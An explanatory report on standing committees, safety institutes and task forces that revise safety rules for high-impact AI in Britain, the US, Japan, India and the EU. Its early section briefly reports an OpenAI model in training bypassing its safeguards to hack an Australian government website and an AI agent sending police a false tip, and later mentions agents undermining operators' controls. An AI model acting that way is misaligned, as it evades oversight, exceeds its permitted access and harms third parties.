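# Standing committees and technical groups that update safety rules for high-impact AI

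## What these bodies are and what they keep up to date

Since 2023, several governments have created standing bodies whose duties include revising the rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some consist of ministers or senior officials, some of outside experts, and some of government scientists who test AI models. These bodies have a continuing mandate, membership and staff, whereas an ordinary commission ends once it has delivered its report.

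The argument for making these bodies permanent is that AI changes quickly. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, observed in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that AI developers replace their products every month or quarter, whereas technology policymakers were used to change from year to year. A rule that suits one generation of models may fit the next badly, and somebody has to notice and rewrite it.

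### The dangers in question

High-impact AI means AI systems whose failure or misuse could seriously harm many people, critical services or national security. Catastrophic risk is narrower and covers mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars or more, though the exact thresholds vary by law. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed on a rough account of where such dangers come from. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), attributed them to deliberate misuse and to problems of control, in which a system departs from what people intend. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Accidents are another source of danger.

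Each category has a recent, small example. For misuse, a cyberattack in late November 2026 forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators were still at work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). For accident, an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one) sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, the Associated Press mentioned in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). For loss of control, a model that OpenAI was training bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, AFP reported in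 *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The boundaries between the categories are loose. For example, the Philadelphia case belongs with the Australian one if the agent acted against its operator's instructions. None of these events was close to catastrophic, and they are useful to a rule-making body partly because each exposed a weakness while the harm was still limited.

### The rules that a body revises

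In this report, a protocol is any written rule or procedure for handling high-impact AI that a body can revise. Protocols range from binding law to advice that companies may ignore.

A legal threshold is a figure or condition in legislation that decides when a duty applies. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, whether or not the attacks involved AI. The threshold there is the line between a serious attack and a lesser one. A code of practice describes conduct that a regulator will accept as good evidence of compliance. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that follow the code for general-purpose models are presumed to comply with the law, while other companies must prove compliance by means that Araujo and colleagues call more burdensome.

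Technical standards are specifications that engineers and auditors in different countries can apply in the same way. One of them, ISO/IEC 42007, will give auditors a framework for judging whether an AI system meets stated requirements. It was still in development when the Japan AI Safety Institute described it in March 2026. A test method sets out how evaluators should measure something. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has invited comments until 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

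Finally, a response plan covers what to do once something has gone wrong. In 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists their five phases as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. One discovery can require changes to several protocols. For example, an agent that escapes from a test may expose a fault in the test method, a gap in the response plan and a reporting threshold that is too high.

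### The update cycle

Keeping protocols current takes a cycle of seven steps. Somebody observes an event or a new danger and reports it to the body. Staff analyse the report, and they or an expert committee turn the analysis into a proposal. A person or group with authority decides. The body then publishes the new text and later checks whether the change had the intended effect. If it did not, that finding is treated as a new observation and the cycle begins again. The update lag is the time between the original event or discovery and the resulting rule change.

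Britain went through the early steps in public in November 2026. The AI Security Institute, the government's technical body, had observed that AI companies were relying more and more on AI to build their next models. It analysed the consequences in a letter to the Prime Minister, which he asked it to publish. The letter's warning, as The Straits Times quoted it, was that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham turned this into a proposal for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails:

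- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The decision Burnham wants would come at the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, a year after the letter, and he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

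The cycle can also fail for reasons other than delay. Observation fails when the body cannot examine the systems. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Observation can also fail when testers have full access but look in the wrong place. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake made along the way. Reporting is often voluntary. Burnham's guardrails include having AI developers report incidents promptly, but for now he is only requesting this.

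How much analysis these bodies can do depends partly on their staffing. The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. It estimated that the American centre and the EU's AI Office had 60 each and the British institute had 200. It attributed its small staff to a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits of civil-service employment. A government plan of December 2025 calls for roughly doubling its numbers. The institute also reported difficulty responding flexibly and promptly after analysis, because it draws on many partner organisations, each with its own information rules, under several layers of governance.

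In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The centre has continued to issue general guidance, including the ten practices on incidents, but outsiders no longer get its findings on individual models, which they would need to judge whether the guidance fits the danger.

Checking whether a rule works is probably the easiest step to skip. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the Associated Press reported, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Without monitoring, a government cannot learn whether a pact needs changing. Japan offers a modest example of doing this step properly. In 2024, Japan's AI safety institute published a guide to red teaming, which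 means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It then tried the method on a prototype AI system and in March 2025 added detailed procedures based on the trial. The guide is not binding, however, so the institute could revise it without the negotiation that a binding rule would require.

### Who does the work

Three kinds of body divide these steps among them. One is a group of ministers or senior officials that makes the decisions. Britain's newest example is the AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 and will chair. In the United States, the president's Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, also places AI policy near the top of government. Such a group can settle disputes between departments and commit money, but it has no laboratory and its members have many other duties.

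An expert committee advises officials and brings knowledge they lack. Its members usually keep their jobs in universities, companies or civil society. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code for companies that develop, supply or use AI, has a study group of this sort. The Japan AI Safety Institute and the economy ministry jointly run its secretariat and work on continuous updates. Version 1.1 came out in April 2025, with new material on emerging risks and recent technology, and version 1.2 followed in March 2026.

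A technical institute tests AI systems and studies the results. Governments usually call it a safety institute, though official names vary. It usually has no enforcement power, and its findings matter only if a decision-making group uses them. Countries link institutes to decision-makers in different ways. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies discuss policy through a liaison conference and a steering committee, and the institute follows their directives. Britain put its institute inside the science and technology ministry, an arrangement that the Japan AI Safety Institute describes as unifying policy and technical decisions.

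### The safety institutes since 2023

Britain created the first AI safety institute. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus official work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute's list of its posts shows that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and that in April it agreed to test jointly with the United States. By the end of the year the two institutes had together evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

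Araujo and colleagues surveyed these bodies in October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had one. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were part of government, employed technical specialists, worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The researchers identified three functions built around these evaluations.

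Research came first in Britain and the United States. The British institute worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. On standards, the study separated developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it up, from setting one, which makes it a rule that people follow and authorities can often enforce. The first wave mostly developed standards. Only the EU's AI Office, which the study places outside the first wave, had its work tied to a regulatory process. Cooperation, the remaining function, included summits, agreements to exchange test results, and an international scientific report on AI safety that the British institute coordinated. In 2024, only Britain had published substantial work on evaluations, and Japan's institute had said it would do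 no research and development of its own.

Araujo and colleagues regarded the institutes' lack of regulatory power as mostly an advantage. Small expert bodies could move fast and keep out of political fights, and companies had a reason to cooperate because refusing might bring stronger enforcement. This incentive lasts only while companies believe in the threat. The study also recorded criticisms that the institutes' focus was too narrow, that they duplicated the work of existing standards organisations, and that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

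Both leading institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* defined its field as serious risks with security implications, including weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, although it gained a new team on criminal misuse. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its tasks would include making voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating "demonstrable risks" to national security, helping with voluntary industry standards,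 and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

In 2026 the American body, which is part of NIST, changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* otherwise repeats that of June 2025 almost word for word. The centre made new agreements in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's according to the Associated Press, and in November it still had no permanent director.

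The AI Security Institute is now a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful models before release, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million. Its role in writing protocols is growing. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that Britain left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The AI Security Institute is to produce the international standards that Burnham promised for the G20, but it still has no power to impose them.

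## What makes a body standing, and how its work is divided

Four tests distinguish a body built to last from one that has only lasted so far: a legal basis that outlasts a government, a continuing mandate, its own staff, and a duty to review. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. It survived a change of governing party in July 2024 and has grown since, but both parties wanted it. A later government may not, and no law would stop that government from closing it.

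### The four tests

A body passes the test of legal basis if an incoming government cannot close it on its own authority in its first weeks. In most countries, this means that closing the body requires repealing an act of the legislature. A body created by executive order, ministerial notification or office memorandum fails the test, because the next holder of the same office can cancel any of these with a signature. In parliamentary systems the difference is one of degree, since a government with a majority can also repeal a statute. But it has to do so in public, and usually over months, which gives the body's defenders time to oppose the repeal.

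A mandate is continuing if no single piece of work can complete it. Keeping test methods current is a continuing mandate, but reporting on the risks of AI is not, because that task ends with the report. A body whose founding document sets a renewal date can still qualify, so long as the same duties would carry on after renewal.

A body's own staff are people whose main job is its work and who stay when the members change. Most committees meet a few times a year, and between meetings someone has to read the incident reports, keep the files and draft the amendments. If that person works in a ministry's policy division, the head of the division decides how much of this work gets done.

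The duty to review requires a group to re-examine particular protocols, at a set interval or after a set kind of event, and to publish the outcome. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its main air-quality standards every five years, and citizens can sue when it misses the date. Terms of reference often contain only an invitation to study a subject, which a group can take up or ignore for years.

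A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. One that has a statute, a mandate and a large staff may last for decades without changing a rule if it has no duty to review its rules. A body with a strict duty to review will miss its review deadlines if it has no staff.

### Task forces, inquiries and consultations

A task force brings together people with other jobs to work on one problem for a limited time. It can move quickly because its members already hold authority elsewhere, but if interest fades early, nobody may be obliged to finish. India's government formed a committee on AI and copyright that completed its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 the second paper did not exist and the members had not met since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by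 months* (2026).

An inquiry examines something that has already happened, publishes its findings and closes, so it cannot follow up on its recommendations. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 closed in August 2004, a month after its report came out, and its former members founded a private organisation to track whether the government was carrying out the commission's recommendations.

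A consultation has no members. A government publishes a text, collects comments until a closing date and decides what to do with them. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how India's present AI policy went through this process. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its most senior adviser on science. That group appointed a subcommittee, whose draft report drew more than 2,500 public submissions. In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a drafting committee to review the comments and write the final text. India used three temporary groups and a consultation to produce this one document, whose main institutional advice was to stop relying on such temporary arrangements.

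### India's plan and what the ministry set up

Ravindran and colleagues recommended an AI Governance Group that would be "small, permanent and effective" and would coordinate policy across the whole government. The group would make decisions, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief it on new AI capabilities, regulatory gaps, foreign developments and diplomacy. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and give both bodies risk assessments. Regulators such as the central bank would continue to monitor harm, issue guidance and enforce the law in their own sectors. A worrying test result could pass from the institute to the committee, then to the group, and then to a regulator whose representative had taken part in the discussion.

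In February 2026, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, PIB, still described the proposal as "a permanent inter-agency mechanism". MeitY announced the actual group in April, under a longer name. The table compares the proposal with the member list in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*.

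| | Proposed in November 2025 | Constituted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Governance Group | AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT, with the junior minister as vice chair |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and IT, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | Electronics and IT, Science and Technology, Telecommunications, Economic Affairs |
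| Advisers | Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser; NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, NITI Aayog, National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection, plus sector bodies such as the central bank and the securities regulator | None |

The absence of sector regulators from the group attracted the most comment. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, called it a notable gap that had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. It matters a great deal for updating rules, because India's policy is to govern uses of AI through sector regulators and leave the underlying technology alone. The Reserve Bank of India writes the rules for banks, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India writes them for phone networks. Under its terms of reference, the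 group must coordinate policy across these regulators, but none of them takes part in its decisions. If the group concludes that a rule is out of date, it has to persuade a regulator that did not hear the evidence. Information may also reach the group more slowly, since a regulator is often the first public body to learn that an AI system has failed in a bank or a network.

There is a case for the smaller membership. The proposal's illustrative list named at least fourteen institutions, a lot for a group meant to be small, and regulators may find it harder to act independently of a minister who chairs a group they belong to. Inviting regulators to relevant meetings without making them members would address both concerns. The smaller membership also drops the home and foreign ministries, which has attracted less notice. The home ministry is responsible for policing, so the group now hears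 about criminal misuse of AI mainly from the security council's representative. The states have no seat either, although they already use AI in welfare, farming, policing and schools. NDTV Profit's *Labour Transition To Broader Adoption Base*, an opinion article, proposes a standing mechanism for consulting them.

As a minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw can take the group's proposals to cabinet and defend them in parliament, which a scientific adviser could not do. But he also holds the railways and broadcasting portfolios, and his ministry, MeitY, has the job of promoting AI as well as regulating it. MeitY's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, convenes the group and also chairs the expert committee that advises it. MeitY therefore supplies the advice, convenes the meeting and chairs it, whereas the advice would have gone to somebody outside the ministry if the Principal Scientific Adviser had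 chaired the group. The committee's other members include two academics and three industry associations, which raises questions about conflicts of interest.

Six of the group's nine terms of reference repeat the guidelines almost word for word, including studying emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments. The other three are new and give the group economic work. It must draw up a ten-year roadmap for the use of AI, assess effects on the labour market in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026) carried an official statement that traces these three to the Economic Survey, an annual government report, which had asked for an authority to align AI with jobs and social stability. The criteria for sorting are the availability of data, skills, legal frameworks and capacity for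 labour adjustment. They do not include the results of safety tests, although the exercise could have served as a safety tool, since "defer" means holding a use back.

The group clearly passes the mandate test, one of the four, because its terms set no end date and mostly describe work that never finishes. It does not pass on legal basis, because the ministry constituted it by notification, without an act of parliament. The expert committee's basis is similar. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, which created the committee, is an office memorandum, an internal instruction that the ministry can replace with another. NeGD's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, a government release, calls the committee "a standing expert advisory body", which accurately describes how long it is meant to last but tells us little about how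 well protected it is. The group's ten members all have other posts, so the routine work falls to MeitY. As for review, the group may study regulatory gaps but has no deadline for reporting on them. Ravindran and colleagues had listed continuous review of the whole framework as a long-term action, to follow the laws and standards it would examine.

### What the Indian bodies have done since April 2026

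The group and the expert committee have both been working on a legal framework for AI. Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* reports that in July 2026 they were discussing whether the makers of advanced models should keep "safe harbour", which protects internet intermediaries from liability for what their users post. They also suggested that regulation begin with high-impact sectors such as finance and public services. That advice came amid reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in old banking software, so in this case news of a dangerous capability did reach the body's agenda. The group was also expected to steer most AI funding into a few uses, probably in health, farming and education, that could show results within 12 to 18 months.

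The two bodies also urged the government to speed up work on the safety institute, which was supposed to supply them with evidence. MeitY announced the institute in January 2025, and the foreword to the guidelines described it that November as already established, but the ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026. That October, an official of the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that houses the institute, told Business Standard that its "formal constitution" was still to come (*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). In Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, policy researcher Rudra Chaudhuri objected that no Indian organisation was dedicated to independently testing the models released to Indian users. The group has therefore spent its first months relying on an expert committee to interpret evidence, without a laboratory of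 its own to produce it.

On 8 October Vaishnaw announced that a consultation paper on a new AI law would follow within a month. Until then the government had argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026) later noted that the minister had announced neither a draft law nor a timetable for one. Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had meanwhile asked the government to revise the national AI strategy, which predates large language models, and to review it periodically. Overseeing that strategy had been one of the group's duties for six months.

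The paper had not appeared by early December. In Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, an official said that each time the text was ready, something new happened and the ministry had to update it. The latest development was Anthropic's research on attacks against post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. "We can't have a law which is at standstill," the official said. The complaint is fair, but the delay comes partly from trying to publish a complete text once. A body with a duty to revise could have issued the October version and amended it in December.

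Sector regulators are already acting. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* quotes a ministry official as saying that they should go ahead, and on 30 October the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines that would make phone companies responsible for the AI they use, including AI bought from vendors. The ministry now plans to set out general principles and leave detailed rules to the regulators, so much of the updating will happen in institutions that the group left out. This may work well within a sector, and perhaps faster than a central body could manage. The weak point is coordination between sectors. When a bank's AI agent fails in a way that a phone company's agent could repeat, somebody has to pass on the lesson, and the group is the obvious candidate.

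### The US Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, a few days after technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Its leaders answer to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

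The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window. By 12 February 2027, it must give the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It also commissioned a study of risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists its three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civil and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

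The task force meets none of the four tests. It rests on a presidential announcement and a charter, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authorization from Congress. Its term is 120 days. Its leaders all have other large jobs, and it has turned to the science council for analysis. That council isn't permanent either, since each recent president has had to re-establish it by executive order. The task force's charter requires one report and no later ones. None of this is a fault in a task force, and there is an argument for quickly settling the shape of a permanent system before building one.

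Some of the work the force has taken on does not end in 120 days. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and similar events, and that Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the White House accord. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Somebody will have to receive the companies' reports in March 2027 and every month after that. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for governing AI, and both are permanent bodies with statutes and large professional staffs.

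### A board that was permanent only on paper

The Cyber Safety Review Board is a harder case, because it looked permanent. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028, after Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. The board was meant to investigate serious computer intrusions, explain them in public and recommend changes, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with fifteen members, a mix of officials and security experts from companies.

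The advisory board produced three reports. The first, in July 2022, covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software. The second covered a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$. The third, in April 2024, covered a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which the board judged preventable, and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board had no power to compel anyone, but within weeks the third report had led Microsoft to tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

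On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees. This stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American telephone networks. The board still existed but had no members, and Huffman did not need to revoke Biden's order to empty it.

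The board had met the four tests less well than its reputation suggested. Its mandate was continuing, but the law under which the department created it required the secretary to renew it every two years. The department's cybersecurity agency supplied its staff and money. Biden's order gave it a duty to review the SolarWinds intrusion first, but it examined Log4j instead and never carried out the SolarWinds review. In 2023 the department had asked Congress to write the board into law, but Congress had not done so.

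Defenders of the dismissals can reasonably reply that a new government is entitled to choose its own advisers and that Huffman's memo covered every advisory committee in the department. Those points apply much better to advice than to investigation, however, since the facts of an intrusion do not change with the president. The case also shows that the usual test of legal basis, which asks who can abolish a body, is too narrow, because dismissing all the members at once has the same effect with less trouble. A legal basis that outlasts a government has to protect the membership as well, for instance through fixed terms that end in different years.

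Members of the National Transportation Safety Board serve five-year terms under a statute, but Trump still removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board lost a vote, but its other members and some 400 staff continued the open investigations. The cyber board had no investigators of its own who could carry on without its members.

### The argument for permanence

People who want standing bodies for high-impact AI generally rely on some version of the following argument.

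1. Revising a rule well takes knowledge of why it reads as it does and of what earlier incidents taught.
2. Much of that knowledge disappears when the people who hold it disperse.
3. The best evidence about high-impact AI is in the hands of companies and foreign agencies, which share it more readily with people they expect to deal with again.
4. Building a competent body takes longer than the interval between important changes in AI.
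5. So a government that wants current rules should keep a body in being between crises.

The premises about memory are plausible, but India's experience complicates them. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, served on the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the guidelines, chaired the committee that finished them and now sits on the expert committee. He carried the reasoning through three groups, two of which no longer exist. This works as long as the ministry keeps appointing the same person, but it works less well for case files, confidential test results and the details of near misses, which no individual can take along. The argument from memory is therefore stronger for bodies whose knowledge consists largely of such records.

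Trust matters most when a body cannot compel companies to give evidence. Neither the British institute nor the cyber board ever had subpoena power, so both needed companies to be willing to talk to them. If a legislature gives a body the power to demand evidence, the body needs less trust, and this part of the case weakens. Trust also depends on companies expecting the body to last. A company that has handed over embarrassing details may hesitate to do so again if the people who promised to protect those details have since lost their posts.

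The claim that standing bodies are faster, as usually stated, is the weakest part of the case for them, because temporary groups with a leader's attention start faster. The Super Intelligence Force went from a social media post to an adopted charter in eleven days, while India took about five months to turn a recommendation into a group and has spent more than a year and a half trying to open a safety institute. A standing body should be faster on later cases, once it has hired specialists, obtained security clearances and signed agreements with companies. The cyber board launched about nine months after Biden's order, then finished its Log4j review in about five.

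The argument for standing bodies strongly supports permanent staff, records and agreements. It gives much less support to a permanent committee of ministers, who can assemble in a week when they want to. A government could reasonably keep a small permanent technical secretariat and convene task forces as needed, provided that the secretariat keeps each task force's files after it disbands.

### Drift, self-preservation and slow habits

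One of the three complaints critics make about permanent bodies is that they gradually drift from the purpose that justified them. There is plenty of evidence of drift among AI bodies, and most of it suggests that governments are the cause. India's group acquired its economic duties before it first met. In 2025, Britain narrowed its institute's field to security, and the American centre gained the task of resisting foreign regulation. Some of these changes may be sensible, and a mandate that could never change would also be flawed. A statute can name one core duty, such as reviewing specified protocols, and let ministers add to it but not remove it without going back to the legislature.

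One worry about standing bodies is that they will act to preserve themselves. An organisation whose budget depends on danger has a motive to find danger, keep old rules and overlook the possibility that somebody else could do its work better. The logic is sound, but there is little evidence either way from AI bodies, since the oldest dates from 2023 and several have had more trouble with lack of resources, renaming or never being set up than with resisting closure. The worry is a good reason to have outsiders judge a body's usefulness, but not to make every AI body temporary.

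Slow habits are already visible in standing bodies. Permanent organisations accumulate clearances, consultations and precedents, and people defend each one. Japan's institute has trouble responding promptly, and MeitY's consultation paper is late although two standing bodies are working on the subject. Permanence did not cause the events that overtook the paper, but it did not give the two bodies a way to cope with them. A fixed review date helps because staff must publish what they know by that day and leave the rest for the next round.

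The usual remedy for all three complaints is an expiry date. Since 1972, American law has ended most federal advisory committees after two years unless someone renews them. The value of an expiry date depends on who decides on renewal. The secretary of homeland security could both extend the cyber board and remove all its members, so the renewal requirement gave no outsider a reason to look at its work. In Texas, by contrast, most state agencies face an expiry date, usually every twelve years, and a commission of legislators and members of the public first reviews each agency and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it.

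Expiry dates have drawbacks that their advocates tend to understate. Skilled staff leave as the date approaches, and a company that dislikes a rule can try to wait out the body that enforces it. A legislature can also let an agency lapse by accident. In 2019 Texas lawmakers failed to agree on a bill to continue the board that licenses plumbers, and Governor Greg Abbott had to keep it going by executive order. A body that oversees catastrophic risk could lapse this way in the middle of an emergency. It is probably safer to hold an outside review on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, with a published report and a vote in the legislature, and to let the body continue if the vote does not take place. A task force should instead end on its set date unless somebody makes a public case for keeping it.

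## Which rules can be changed, by whom and how quickly

California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether the state's legal definition of a frontier model still fits the technology, but it cannot change the definition. The European Commission can change the equivalent threshold in EU law, and its change stands unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The EU can therefore probably update its rule faster than California can.

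The protocols for high-impact AI range from statutes that only a legislature can amend to safety policies that a company can rewrite when it likes. The times below are estimates where nobody has yet completed a revision.

| Protocol | Who changes it | Main steps | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (California's SB 53) | Legislature and governor | Bill, committees, votes in both houses, signature | About a year |
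| Delegated threshold (EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations) | European Commission, subject to a veto | Expert consultation, adoption, objection period | Six months to a year |
| Code of practice (EU general-purpose AI code) | AI Office, independent drafters and companies | Drafts, comments, official assessment, signatures | Nine months or more |
| Technical standard (EN 18286) | Standards bodies; the Commission cites it | Drafting, public enquiry, vote, citation | Two to three years |
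| Test method | The institute or agency that published it | Trial, draft, comments, new version | Weeks to months |
| Company safety framework | Company leadership | Internal approval, publication | Days to months |

Rules with less legal force are not always quicker to change. Standards are voluntary, yet they take the longest to change of anything in the table, because committees from many countries have to agree on the wording.

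### Statutes and delegated thresholds

Changing a definition in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires a bill that both houses pass and the governor signs. In 2026, legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of their session, and Governor Gavin Newsom had 30 days to decide on them, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Most new statutes take effect the following 1 January. An urgency bill takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

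Preparing a proposal is much quicker than passing it. Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026), and the state released the proposals on 18 November. They include mandatory baseline standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

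All of this needs the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

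Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Operations are individual computer calculations, and their total is a rough measure of the computing power used to train the model. Developers of models above this threshold have extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission may amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated power, which is authority that a legislature gives another body to change specified parts of a law without passing a new one.

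To change the figure, the European Commission drafts a delegated act and consults experts from the member states, usually with a few weeks for public comment. It then adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Each has three months to object and can extend that period by three more. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

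The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's capabilities and number of users. A slightly outdated threshold therefore does less damage, because the Commission can add models that the threshold misses.

### Codes, standards and test methods

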